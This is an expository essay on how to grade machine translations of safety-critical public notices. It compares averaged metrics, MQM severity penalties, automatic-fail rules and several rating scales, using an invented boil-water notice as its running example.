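
To check the thresholds, four people compared samples of translations into English with English references and graded them from 1 to 5, where 3 meant just usable. The samples covered seven combinations of system and language. Average grades correlated closely with the automatic scores, at 0.94 for BLEU and 0.97 for chrF++. On a straight line fitted to the data, a grade of 3 corresponded to a BLEU score of 23.49 and a chrF++ score of 45.11. The chrF++ threshold was therefore about right, and the BLEU threshold could be lower.

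With only seven data points, Bansal and colleagues rightly call this preliminary. They also did not check translations out of English. The larger problem is what the averages leave out:

| Translation into English | Average grade | Sentences with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Microsoft | 4.53 | 0 to 2.4%, depending on the grader |
| Lingala, Microsoft | 3.55 | 7.1% |
| Eritrean Tigrinya, Microsoft | 3.08 | 11.3% |
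| Dinka, Gemini | 1.85 | 38 to 60%, depending on the grader |

Microsoft's Lingala system narrowly passed both thresholds, but one sentence in 14 got the lowest grade, which covers translations that are incomprehensible or dangerously misleading. By the same calculation as for the hospital instructions, a seven-sentence message, the length of the boil-water notice, would have up to about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one dangerously misleading sentence. Even a much lower chance would be too high for an evacuation order.

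An average threshold is therefore more useful for ruling systems out than for approving them. The Dinka system's low score is enough to show that nobody should use it for health advice. A high score means most sentences will probably be understandable, but it doesn't guarantee that the next message will name the right side of the river.

Bansal and colleagues know that many researchers distrust BLEU, but they answer that human graders are expensive and hard to find for many of these languages, and that learned metrics don't cover all of them. Emergency managers are already using the tools, and even a rough average is better than judging a tool's quality in every language from the one language a colleague happened to speak, as some of them have done.

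### What averages are good for

Averages are most useful for comparing systems over many texts. They don't require anyone to decide which facts matter, and graders often disagree about that. They can also be accurate when the individual judgements behind them are inaccurate, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

Min and colleagues saw this when they replaced human checkers with models. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a small LLaMA model combined with a second statistical check. But ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting false facts, while the LLaMA method's mistakes were more evenly split between accepting false facts and rejecting true ones. For two of the three systems tested, the LLaMA method's score was closer to the human score. The two methods' scores for 12 models and a set of human-written biographies had a correlation of 0.99.

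The advantage disappears when a grader needs a verdict on a single text. *The Great Nugget Recall* compared automatic scores with scores that relied on human assessors, for 45 sets of answers from competing systems. With scores averaged over all the questions, the two methods put about 95 percent of the pairs of systems in the same order when the assessors had edited an automatic list of nuggets, and about 87 percent when they had written the list themselves. On single questions, the figure was only 68 to 77 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. (These percentages convert the paper's rank correlations, ignoring ties.) The researchers conclude that their method is "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers".

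Even a comparison of systems can mislead if the systems make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two systems each translate 1,000 notices with ten facts apiece. System X gets the area wrong in 30 notices, system Y gets the cause wrong in 60, and neither makes any other errors. X has a precision of 99.7 percent and Y only 99.4, so a city that goes by the average will choose X, even though 30 of X's notices would send people the wrong instructions and none of Y's would.

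Errors in the references can also change how systems rank. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems using references with swapped names, up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems switched order. In the real references from the annual translation competitions of 2022 to 2024, expert graders found at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of segments, depending on the language pair.

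## Severity weights and automatic-fail rules

A grader can make a crucial error count for more by giving it a much larger penalty than other errors before adding up the penalties, or by using an automatic-fail rule, under which one such error fails the whole output. Professional translators use both methods. The two often give the same result for a short notice but can give opposite results for a long leaflet.

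### How MQM works

The best-known scheme of penalties is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of a project funded by the European Union and first appeared in 2014. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the current version. Before the grading starts, somebody decides which types of error matter for the text and sets a pass mark. The grader then compares the translation with the source text:

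1. Mark the words that are wrong.
2. Name the type of error. MQM has seven broad types. One of them, accuracy, includes mistranslations, omissions and additions.
3. Grade the severity as neutral, minor, major or critical.
4. Give the error 0, 1, 5 or 25 penalty points, depending on its severity.
5. Add up the points and divide by the number of words, usually those of the source text.
6. Turn the result into a score and compare it with the pass mark.

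The basic formula is

score = 100 − 100 × (penalty points / number of words)

A minor error has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is, and a major error has a serious one. A critical error makes the entire text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm. The "neutral" label is for matters of taste and for faults that aren't the translator's.

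Users can change the default penalties of 1, 5 and 25, though Lommel and colleagues advise keeping the steep rise from one level to the next. Many keep the defaults, including *LQM* (2026), which sorts translation errors by linguistic level. Users can also give some types of error extra weight. An example in *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of an online guide to MQM, has ten minor errors of ordinary weight and two major errors of a type that counts double. The total is 10 × 1 + 2 × 5 × 2 = 30 points.

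In the 58-word boil-water notice, outputs A and B each contain one critical error, and the wrong cause in output C is a minor one:

| Output | Penalty points | MQM score |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong area) | 25 | 56.9 |
| B (formula line missing) | 25 | 56.9 |
| C (wrong cause) | 1 | 98.3 |

This is a large improvement on the averages, which gave A the same score as C or a higher one. With a pass mark of 95, A and B fail and C passes, as the water engineer would want. But at 99, which Lommel and colleagues give as a typical pass mark, C would fail too, because even a minor error takes off 1.7 points in so short a text.

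### The same error in a longer text

MQM divides penalty points by length so that a long translation doesn't score lower just because it has more room for errors. This makes sense for minor errors but not for critical ones. One critical error takes 25 points off a 100-word notice, lowering its score to 75, but only 2.5 points off a 1,000-word leaflet, which scores 97.5. If the pass mark is 95, the notice fails and the leaflet passes, although both name the wrong side of the river.

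A higher pass mark only changes the length at which this happens. The table shows how long a text with one critical error and no other faults has to be in order to pass. The three higher marks are examples from Lommel and colleagues:

| Pass mark | Shortest text that passes |
|---|---|
| 95 | 500 words |
| 97.2 (technical help that users give each other) | about 900 words |
| 99 (typical) | 2,500 words |
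| 99.5 (legal texts) | 5,000 words |

Because these marks are all so close to 100, many organizations stretch the scale, so a raw score of 99 might appear as 90. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change which texts pass.

Graders of long documents often check only a sample, typically 500 to 5,000 words, so a critical error outside the sample does not lower the score.

Some users of MQM have noticed that its formula allows too many errors in long texts. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose graders would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation. In proportion, a seven-page sample could contain up to about seven such errors and pass, but the graders wanted to fail it at three or four. Lommel and colleagues therefore propose a curve on which the number of tolerable errors rises ever more slowly with length. This fits how readers lose patience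 with a careless text. It doesn't solve the problem of a crucial error, because the tolerance still rises, and a household that doesn't boil its water is in the same danger however many correct pages surround the mistake.

Larger penalties help more. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) gives 50 penalty points for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, and divides the total by the number of characters instead of words. It counts any sample under 1,500 characters as 1,500, so small errors don't ruin the mark of a short text. If every error type has a weight of 1, outputs A and B get 0 out of 100 and output C gets 97. The 1,000-word leaflet, at about 6,000 characters, gets 75.

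With a pass mark of 95, a critical error would fail any text of up to roughly 30,000 characters, or 5,000 words. For most public notices, a penalty this large has the same effect as an automatic-fail rule.

### Failing the whole text

Educational testing calls the two approaches compensatory and conjunctive scoring. In compensatory scoring, strengths offset faults. If the pass mark is an average of 60, a medical student who gets 90 for talking to patients and 40 for treating them passes with 65. In conjunctive scoring, the student must meet each requirement separately, and fails because of the 40.

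Some clinical exams apply the conjunctive approach to single steps, called "critical actions". A candidate who doesn't give adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction fails the case, even if they take a careful history and reassure the family.

MQM's formula is compensatory, but organizations can add a conjunctive rule to it. According to Lommel and colleagues, many quality systems automatically fail a translation for one critical error. ISO's guidance, *Translation services* (2024), describes evaluation as a decision "to accept or reject a product" and covers critical errors and severity levels in separate clauses. Balbo's introduction to the guidance, *ISO 5060:2024*, gives the example of a single wrong number in a medical translation, which could be critical because of the danger to patients. The client and the translation company decide together what counts as critical.

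Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, graded the same translations with and without an automatic-fail rule. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translated 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen, ten from a work of medical theory and ten from a book of drug recipes. At least two experts reviewed each of the 60 translations and discussed their differences until they agreed on every error. A translation needed 87 points to pass and 95 for a high pass.

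On points alone, 96.7 percent of the translations of the theoretical work passed. When a single critical error meant failure, the pass rate fell to 86.7 percent. For the drug recipes, it fell from 63.3 to 43.3 percent. Across both texts, nine translations had enough points to pass but contained a critical error. A translation of a 300-word English passage loses about 8 points for such an error, so an otherwise good one can still score above 87.

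The rule also revealed a difference between the two books that barely showed in the averages. Without the three hardest drug passages, the books' average scores were 95.2 and 93.1. Under the automatic-fail rule, 86.7 percent of the theoretical translations passed, but only 61.9 percent of the remaining drug translations did. The pass rates matter more to someone who wants to use one particular recipe. The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably make fewer errors, but the same arithmetic would apply.

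### The argument for automatic failure

The case for the rule has three premises:

1. The text has one function.
2. A crucial error defeats that function.
3. No other merit of the text restores it.

If all three are true, a text with a crucial error fails its purpose, and a passing grade is misleading. Output A, for example, tells homes north of the river that they don't need to boil their water, when the notice exists to get them to do so. Its correct phone number doesn't make up for this. MQM itself defines a critical error as one that makes "the entire content unfit for intended purpose", so it is odd for a formula to pass such a text because it is long.

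Each premise is open to objection, however.

A text can serve several groups. Output B works for the 9,700 households without infants, but a single "fail" makes it look as useless as a notice in which every line is wrong.

A defender of the rule can apply the argument to each group of readers separately. For a parent, the notice's function is to explain how to make formula safely, and output B doesn't do that. The city should therefore make the one-sentence correction before sending the output.

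That answer assumes there is time for a correction. With the invented losses used earlier, the average household loses 5.2 points if it gets output B and 39.6 if it gets no translation. If nobody can correct output B in time, the city should probably send it anyway. An automatic fail is therefore best understood as "fix this before sending it, if you can".

**Graders disagree on severity.** An automatic-fail rule lets a single severity label decide the verdict on the whole text, and these labels are unreliable. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of MQM grades for the same English-to-German translations, each produced by different professionals. The two groups marked overlapping errors in 50.2 percent of cases, and both overlapped and chose the same severity in only 23.7 percent. So when they found the same error, they agreed on its severity a little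 less than half the time. Both groups called about two-thirds of their errors minor, so they would have agreed more than half the time by chance.

Judge models have trouble with severity too. Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, tested a GPT-4o-based judge on translations with equal numbers of minor and major errors. The judge labelled 64 percent of the items major and 19 percent minor. A judge with a similar bias towards "critical" would fail many harmless texts.

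A disputed severity label changes a weighted score less in a long text than in a short one. Changing an error from major to critical takes only 2 points off a 1,000-word leaflet but 34 off the boil-water notice, so a weighted score for a short text is hardly more robust than a pass/fail verdict.

Graders are also likely to disagree less about the errors that matter most. Kocmi and colleagues had two other groups mark errors with a simpler method. When one group found a major error in a passage, the other marked some error there 85 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for minor errors. A rubric that names the readers and asks what each would do should reduce disagreement further, as the clinical one described earlier did. Organizations can also have a second expert confirm any critical error before failing the text, as Zainaldin and colleagues did.

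Some texts don't need a "critical" level. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a paper on translating memes, uses only minor and major because its researchers found no meaningful difference between major and critical errors in fluent meme translations. That is reasonable for jokes, where a bad mistake does little more than ruin the joke. It would be a poor choice for a notice, where one major error might cause an unnecessary phone call and another might make a baby ill.

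**Long texts nearly always fail under an automatic-fail rule.** Suppose each 100-word passage has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a critical error. A 1,000-word leaflet then has about a 10 percent chance of failing, a 10,000-word handbook 63 percent, and a 30,000-word handbook 95 percent. A rule that fails almost every handbook doesn't help anyone choose between them. It also exaggerates the damage, since a wrong dose on page 80 doesn't make the advice on page 3 worse.

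An automatic-fail rule should apply to the smallest part of a document that people use on its own. In a medical handbook, this might be the entry for one drug. An entry with the wrong dose fails, and the other entries keep their grades. The publisher should still correct the dose before printing, because the other entries don't help a reader who needs that drug. A city can grade each notice in a collection the same way.

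A scholar who reads Greek can spot and correct an isolated mistake in a translation of Galen, and will save time if the rest is good. Zainaldin and colleagues therefore recommend the automatic-fail rule for readers who can't check the source, and suggest that the plain score may suit experts better. The stricter rule suits a translated boil-water notice because most people who receive one can't check it against the original.

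Developers also need to know which system is better, and a verdict of pass or fail discards most of the evidence. Galen's drug recipes are a good example, with ten translations per model:

| Model | Average score | Failed on points | Failed with the automatic-fail rule | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.9 | 5 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude | 81.2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini | 83.4 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

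Under the automatic-fail rule, ChatGPT and Claude look equally bad, although ChatGPT made a third more critical errors. Systems are also hard to tell apart when failures are rare. By the usual statistical standards, a city would need about 2,300 notices from each of two systems to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent.

A grader can keep the automatic-fail rule and still report the number of critical errors and the score beside the verdict. The report on output A would read "fail, one critical error (wrong area), 56.9 points". The city uses the verdict to decide whether to send the notice, and the developer uses the error count and score to compare systems. VITAL's flags already appear beside precision and recall.

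### How researchers grade translations now

The organizers of research competitions mostly want to rank systems and have largely dropped the critical severity level. In 2021, WMT adopted a modified form of MQM for its human grading. According to Kim, this version has no critical errors and limits the penalty for a sentence to 25 points, which is the penalty for five major errors or one completely failed translation.

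Kocmi and colleagues proposed error span annotation (ESA) as a cheaper alternative. The grader marks each error in the translation as minor or major but doesn't name its type. An omission leaves no words to mark, so the grader marks a special "missing" tag. The grader then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. In the guidelines, 33 means some of the meaning is preserved, 66 means most of it is, and 100 means the translation is perfect.

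Kocmi and colleagues have the grader choose a score instead of summing penalties, because a sum grows with length. A passage with two major errors loses 10 points, and the same passage printed twice loses 20, although the translation is no worse. They ask the grader to identify the errors first, so that the grader has them in view when choosing the score.

In a test with 12 systems and a human translation, ESA ranked 94.9 percent of pairs in the same order as an earlier, more thorough MQM evaluation. A new round of MQM grading did equally well but took longer, typically 49 seconds per passage compared with 34 for ESA.

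ESA is less suitable for deciding whether to send a notice. Output A preserves most of the meaning, so a grader who follows the guidelines closely would score it between 66 and 100.

WMT (2026) also uses two severities in its task for automatic graders. A minor error leaves the core message intact, while a major one confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source, for example with incorrect information. Omissions have a separate field, which can be empty, minor or major. This is useful because missing words can't be highlighted, but each segment has only one such field, so two missing instructions in the same segment count as one.

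WMT turns the labels into a score by starting from 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. If the boil-water notice is a single segment, output A scores 90. Output C gives incorrect information about the cause, so by WMT's definition it could easily score 90 too. The published conversion covers only marked words, so it is unclear how many points output B would lose.

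WMT runs a related task in which graders must decide whether a segment is free of errors. This is the strictest form of conjunctive scoring, since one awkward phrase is enough to fail a segment. It would reject output A, but also output C and many other outputs that are safe to send.

The RATE protocol (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*) addresses a different complaint about two-level schemes. Translation systems are now so good that many of their remaining errors fall somewhere between minor and major, so RATE grades severity from 1 to 5. The grader also names the type of each error and gives the passage separate scores out of 100 for accuracy and fluency. The overall RATE score is the sum of the severities, so lower is better.

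Thirteen professional linguists used RATE on English-to-Russian translations by seven leading systems and a human. They found an average of 4.66 errors per passage, about seven times as many as the 0.65 in WMT's ESA grading of the same material. Their median time per passage was more than six minutes, compared with about half a minute for the ESA grading.

Differences in the graders and the time they took probably explain more of the extra errors than the protocol does. A separate group that used ordinary ESA, but worked more slowly than WMT's graders, found 3.34 errors per passage. An automatic-fail rule depends on graders finding the critical errors, so a text can pass because a hurried grader missed one.

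When accuracy and fluency were scored separately, the best systems beat the human translation in accuracy but not in fluency. The human translation scored 80.8 for accuracy, behind 83.7 for the system Dubformer and 82.4 for Claude 3.5, but had the highest fluency score, 87.1. Popov and colleagues conclude that graders should pay more attention to fluency. Most of them work for Yandex, whose system ranked higher for fluency than for accuracy, so they have some interest in that conclusion. Their advice is sensible for novels and social media but less so for warnings.

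RATE's sum of severities also gives a crucial error very little extra weight. Output A would get 5 points for the wrong area. A translation with the right area and two clumsy phrases of severity 3 would get 6 and rank below Output A.

The accuracy scores have a different weakness, which affects output B. Passages with more mistranslations had lower accuracy scores, with a rank correlation of −0.62, but for omissions the correlation was only −0.02. Omissions were rare, at 0.17 per passage, which limits how strong the correlation could be. But translations that were too vague were slightly rarer and equally severe on average, and their correlation was −0.21. The omissions may have occurred mainly in otherwise good passages, or the linguists may have marked them but given them little thought when choosing a score. In both cases, a city that looked only at the accuracy score could easily overlook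 the missing formula line, even though the grader had marked it.

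## What the label "partly correct" should mean

A grader who has found the missing formula line still has to grade the whole output, which will get a middle grade on most rating scales. The labels for middle grades sound alike ("most meaning", "kind of", "partially supported"), but a text with one crucial error can get nearly the best grade on one scale and the worst on another.

### The same output on seven scales

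Some scales measure only how much of the source's meaning an output keeps. *Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides (Koehn, 2018), lists the grades of the old adequacy scale for machine translation: 5 for "all meaning", 4 for "most meaning", 3 for "much", 2 for "little" and 1 for "none". Outputs A, B and C each keep nine of the notice's ten facts, so each gets a 4. Graders were also supposed to consider whether part of the message was "lost, added, or distorted", but the scale has no grade for a small distortion that reverses the message.

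Graders didn't use the scale consistently either. In WMT's 2007 competition, they agreed on the adequacy grade only 38 percent of the time. Koehn gets a kappa of 0.226 by assuming 20 percent agreement by chance, which would be true if graders used all five grades equally often. Kappa rose to 0.373 when graders only had to pick the better of two translations or call them equally good. Such a ranking could put output C above output A, but it couldn't show whether either was fit to send.

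The old wording lives on in ESA's score of 66, for example in the guidelines of *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024).

Nugget grading has a middle label for single facts, "partially supported". *The Great Nugget Recall* defines it only as a fact being "partially captured". The scheme has no label for a contradiction, so a judge could mark the area in output A as partially supported, since only one word is wrong, or as not supported, the same label the missing formula line in output B would get.

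That choice affects the score. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* describes lenient scoring, which gives a partially supported fact half a point, and a weighted score, which counts optional facts half as much as vital ones. Suppose the vital facts are the same five as in the VITAL example, which include the area but not the cause, and the other five facts are optional. If the judge gives output A half a point for the area, its weighted score is (4.5 + 2.5) / 7.5, or 0.93. Output C, with no credit for the cause, gets (5 + 2) / 7.5, also 0.93.

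Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025) used similar labels for whole paragraphs of spoken translation in *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*. They had interpreters and clinicians act out a consultation about a feverish child through Google Translate, then counted partial and complete misinterpretations among 109 paragraphs in each of five languages. Spanish had 13 partial and 12 complete misinterpretations, and French had 2 partial and 11 complete.

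These counts are a poor guide to danger. In one complete misinterpretation, the app registered the English words "little one" as "Italy won", which would probably have confused a French-speaking parent more than misled them. A paragraph with one plausible wrong number might count as only a partial misinterpretation, even though nobody would notice the error.

Other scales mix the amount of content with its importance. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) revises the ESA scale and describes each range of scores more fully. A score of 65 to 80 means "Near-complete transfer, minor inaccuracies" and that the text needs light proofreading. A score of 0 to 20 means "Violation of meaning" and that the text is useless without complete retranslation. Output A partly fits both descriptions. It transfers nearly everything and a proofreader could fix it by changing one word,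 but it also violates the meaning. Two careful graders could therefore score it 45 to 80 points apart.

The fuller descriptions may still be an improvement in general. When professional translators graded one translation at a time, two graders' scores differed by an average of 15.9 points with ordinary ESA and 13.4 with the revised version. The revised version also had a new tutorial and a colour-coded scale with steps of 5 points, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to the descriptions alone.

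The medical benchmark that Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *HealMed* has a similar problem. Medical experts graded machine translations of medical questions and answers from 1 to 5, with separate grades for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Three of the completeness grades could apply to output B:

- A grader who never thinks of infants could give it a 4, for a text that omits only "minor or non-essential details".
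- A grader who counts facts could give it a 3, because "Most of the source meaning is conveyed".
- A grader who does think of infants could give it a 2, because "Core information is not fully preserved".

The experts rarely had to make this choice. The translations averaged 4.88 for completeness, so few can have scored near the middle of the scale.

Finally, some scales grade an output primarily by the consequences of its errors. On the five-point crisis scale that Bansal and colleagues adapted from earlier work, a misleading mistranslation gets the lowest grade even if the rest is perfect, so output A gets a 1. Output C gets a 3, the grade for errors that are "wrong but not misleading". Output B is harder to place because a minor omission gets a 4 and a significant one a 2, but the lowest grade also covers errors with implications for health.

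Graders agreed well on this scale, with a score of 0.79 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they were grading Hindi translations that were nearly all good and Dinka translations that were mostly useless, so they had few difficult decisions.

In *Enabling Medical Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Musleh, Durrani and colleagues (2016) labelled translated conversations between doctors and patients as "helpful in this situation", "misleading", or "doubtful that people will understand it". Output C is helpful and output A is misleading. Output B is helpful to most households but could mislead those with infants.

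Nobody has graded the invented notice on these scales, so the table gives the grades that their wording seems to call for:

| Scale | A (wrong area) | B (formula line missing) | C (wrong cause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old adequacy scale, 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nugget label for the affected fact | partially or not supported | not supported | not supported |
| Interpreting test | partial misinterpretation | partial misinterpretation | partial misinterpretation |
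| Contrastive ESA, 0 to 100 | 0–20 or 65–80 | 45–60 or 65–80 | 65–80 |
| *HealMed* completeness, 1 to 5 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Crisis scale, 1 to 5 | 1 | 1, 2 or 4 | 3 |
| Three-way scale | misleading | helpful or misleading | helpful |

Output A gets the second-best grade on the adequacy scale and the worst on the crisis scale. Both grades are reasonable, because the adequacy scale measures how much of the text is right and the crisis scale measures whether it is safe to use.

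### Two kinds of "partly correct"

Suppose another machine shortens the notice for a text message:

> City Water Department: From 6 p.m. today, homes north of the river must boil tap water for one minute before drinking it. Use bottled water for infant formula.

This version keeps six of the ten facts. It omits the cause, the advice about washing, the phone number and the time of the next update. Some households may boil water for washing when they don't need to, but everyone who follows the message will be safe.

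A grader could fairly call both this message and output A "partly correct", but only the message is safe to act on. A city employee who sees only the label can't tell which of the two to send. One who also sees the share of correct facts will pick output A, because it is nearly complete and the message isn't.

Real grades mix the two as well. In one *HealMed* example, a model was asked about the advantages and disadvantages of different DNA sequencing technologies, but it gave only general points and didn't compare the technologies. A medical expert gave the answer 3 out of 5 for completeness and 5 out of 5 for everything else, including safety. That 3 means that the reader may want to know more, whereas a 3 for output B would mean that some parents could make their babies ill.

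### One label, two labels or two judgements

The simplest option is to keep a single middle label. It is quick to apply and good enough when no single text matters much. Öktem, DeLuca and colleagues (2021), in *Congolese Swahili Machine Translation for Humanitarian Response*, tested a system for translating questions that people had sent to a COVID-19 chatbot. Translators Without Borders, which ran the chatbot, wanted to learn what people were asking about. An error in one question would hardly change what it learned, so "kind of" was a reasonable middle label for whether a translation conveyed the main meaning.

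A single label also works if every text with that label goes to a human editor before anyone else sees it, because the editor will find out what is wrong anyway. But if the editor has 50 partly correct notices and an hour to check them, the label doesn't show which to open first.

Another option is to split the label in two, for example into "incomplete but safe" and "misleading". An employee could then act on the label without interpreting a number. But graders may disagree about what is misleading. Musleh and colleagues had three English speakers compare the same 321 translated sentences with reference translations and label them. One speaker called 47 sentences misleading, while another called 107 misleading.

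Splitting the label also hides how bad a misleading text is, which matters to developers. Suppose the first version of a translation system turns all 100 test notices into gibberish, and the second gets nine facts right in every notice but always names the wrong area. If both failures get the lowest grade, both versions score zero, and the developers can't see that they have nearly solved the problem. A model trained on these grades would also get no reward for the same improvement.

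The crisis scale has this weakness because its lowest grade covers both kinds of failure. Bansal and colleagues give examples of each from Gemini. It turned a Dinka sentence about hand dryers into a story about "the village of the hand". It turned a Kanuri sentence about Turkey seizing ventilators meant for Spain into one about Turkey sending ventilators to Spain. A developer would want to know which kind of failure was more common, because the second output got the topic, the countries and the equipment right.

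Readers need gibberish ranked above a near miss, which is the reverse of the order developers need. With the invented losses used earlier, a household north of the river that reads no English loses 39.6 points on average without a translation, and would lose about the same with gibberish. If it believes a translation that names the wrong area, it loses 99. A single scale therefore can't give both developers and readers the ranking they need.

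The best option is to record separately how much of the source's content the output keeps and whether it preserves the message. An output preserves the message if every group of intended readers, acting on the output alone, would follow the source's instructions, apart from differences that do them little harm.

| Version of the notice | Facts kept | Does the message survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong area) | 9 of 10 | no, for all homes north of the river |
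| B (formula line missing) | 9 of 10 | no, for homes with infants |
| C (wrong cause) | 9 of 10 | yes |
| Text message | 6 of 10 | yes |
| The notice's words in random order | 1 of 10 at most | no, for everyone |

"Partly correct" should then describe only the content. All five versions are partly correct or worse, and a city would use the last column to decide which to send.

Öktem and colleagues already recorded two judgements, asking translators about the main meaning and having them rate each translation from 0 to 10. They suggest that simple evaluations concentrate on the main message because that question is easier and quicker to answer. They left out the usual accuracy and fluency scores as "overly academic" for their purposes. Wanner and colleagues similarly report flags beside precision and recall.

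A second judgement adds work, and it helps only if the two are kept separate. Öktem and colleagues had two translators judge each text and averaged their answers, counting "no" as 0, "kind of" as 2 and "yes" as 4. One "yes" and one "no" therefore averaged 2, the same as two answers of "kind of". But a "yes" and a "no" mean one translator may have seen an error that the other missed, so somebody should look at the text again. The translators gave different answers for 28 percent of the texts. The researchers also excluded texts whose quality ratings differed by more than 3 points, which could have removed some of the most informative disagreements.

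Averaging different criteria causes similar trouble. *HealMed* uses a judge model to score models' answers to medical questions from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including potential harm, and averages the five scores. An answer with four perfect scores and a 1 for harm, the score for advice that could kill someone, would average 4.2. It would probably lose points on other criteria too, but it could still average above 3. *HealMed* also reports the share of answers that score 2 or lower for harm, and a city choosing a chatbot should look at that figure first.

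### A grading procedure

Most steps in the procedure below come from methods already described, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. The grader answers the first two questions before reading the output.

1. Who are the intended readers, and what does the source tell each group to do?
2. Which facts does each group need in order to do it? These are the crucial facts.
3. Is each crucial fact in the output? The grader marks it as correct, vague, missing or altered, and copies out the words that justify the mark.
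4. Does the output add anything that would change what a group does?
5. If each group had only the output, would it do what the source tells it to do? If not, the message fails for that group.
6. What share of all the facts does the output get right, and how well does it read?

The order matters most for omissions. Output B reads like a clear, complete notice about drinking water, so a grader who starts with it may never think of infant formula. A grader who starts with the city's notice will find a line addressed to parents, add it to the list and then look for it in the output.

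In nugget grading, too, assessors decide which facts are vital before they read any answers, so a persuasive answer can't influence the list. *HealMed* has a weaker safeguard. Its instructions for the judge model don't require a list, but they do require a lower completeness score if an answer omits safety-critical qualifiers or warnings that are in the reference answer.

If graders judge the message before they calculate the share of correct facts, a high share can't influence their verdict. A grader who has already written "9 out of 10" may be reluctant to call the text unusable.

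A list for a 58-word notice should take a few minutes to write, and a city that translates the notice into 13 languages can use the same list for every translation. Assessors for *The Great Nugget Recall* needed about two and a half hours per question to write a list by hand, and about an hour to edit one that a model had drafted, but they had to go through many documents for each question.

If several tools translate the notice into the same language, the grader can also save time by comparing the results side by side. In Zouhar and colleagues' main experiment, translators took 53.7 seconds per passage when they saw three translations at once and 77.8 seconds when they saw one at a time. The average gap between two graders' scores also fell, from 20 to 17 points.

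Graders will still sometimes disagree about what readers would do. Naming the readers should help, as with the clinical rubric. A city could easily test this by having two people grade the same 20 notices.

### Hard cases

Some outputs contradict themselves, such as a message with "north of the river" in the heading and "south of the river" in the text below it. For each version, the grader should ask what a reader who believed it would do. Here, some households north of the river would believe the text and drink unboiled water, so the message fails. The grader should also give no credit for the area as a fact, because readers can't tell which version is right. If the heading gave a boiling time of one minute and the text gave three, the message would pass, because both times are safe.

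Wanner and colleagues created a contradiction of this kind, probably by accident, in their altered answer about Geronimo. It calls him a leader of the Sioux but places him in a band of "the Chiricahua Apache". They treat the answer as wrong, as a grader of notices should. A well-informed reader might work out the truth, but someone who had to ask about his tribe probably couldn't.

A crucial fact can also be correct but easy to miss. Most parents will reach the formula line if it comes after the phone number in a 58-word notice, so the output passes. Many will miss it at the end of a three-page leaflet, after a list of office addresses. The fact counts as kept in both cases, but the leaflet's message fails if the source had the line near the top and parents would act before reaching the end. If the line was also easy to miss in the source, the city is at fault.

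Readers will notice some errors. In the interpreting test, a caregiver said in Urdu that the child would normally have had two or three extra diapers, and the doctor heard "between one and 2000 diapers" in English. A doctor would realize this was wrong and ask again. But in Mandarin the app sometimes confused 4 and 10, and a doctor who hears "10" when the parent said "4" may have no reason to ask.

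If everyone would notice an error, a grader can treat it as an omission, because it leaves readers without the fact but doesn't give them a false belief. Such an error is less harmful than one readers would believe, but it can still do harm. The speakers in the interpreting test could see a live transcript of their own words and repeat a sentence if it was wrong. They caught 55 of the 89 misinterpretations this way and corrected 39. A household that receives a notice telling it to boil water "for one year" can't get an immediate correction, so it will have to guess the right time or call the city.

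Vague wording is acceptable if it leads readers to the same action as exact wording. "Boil tap water from this evening" is less exact than "from 6 p.m. today", but most households would do much the same thing with either wording, so the output passes with a "vague" mark for the start time. "Some homes must boil their tap water" fails even though it is true, because readers can't tell from it whether their own home is affected.

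Giving a vague answer half a point makes more sense when nobody has to act on the answer. In an example from *The Great Nugget Recall*, one vital fact was that African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms. The answer mentioned only the "economic benefits" the rulers received, and the judge model marked the fact as partially supported. The answer is less informative than it should be, but it still leads a student toward the right explanation.

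If the source is wrong, the grader needs to keep the grade separate from the decision to send the translation. Suppose the city writes "south" instead of "north" by mistake and the machine translates it faithfully. The translation deserves full marks, but a grader who notices the mistake should tell the city immediately, and the city should correct the source and have it translated again. A machine that changes "south" to "north" without saying so has still altered a fact, as in the earlier case of a lucky error. The machine would do better to translate the notice as written and point out the possible mistake.

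Two omissions can do harm together even if each is harmless alone. If an output leaves out "City Water Department", a suspicious resident can still call 555-0100 to check that the notice is real. If it leaves out the phone number, the resident can look up the department. If it leaves out both, the notice is an anonymous message about dangerous water, and some residents will take it for a hoax and ignore it. Neither fact would necessarily be on the list of crucial facts, so a grader who only checks the list could miss the problem. The fifth question in the procedure would reveal it, because the grader has to imagine a resident with the whole output and nothing else.

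The last difficulty is that some facts are crucial to only a few readers. A grader can't consider every possible reader, so a workable limit is to include every group that the source addresses, however small, and anyone else the city names as an intended reader. The formula line shows that the city was writing for parents of infants, so output B fails for them even though they are only 3 percent of households. The notice has no advice for people who use tap water in a home dialysis machine. If they need some, the omission is in the source, and a translation should not lose marks for it.

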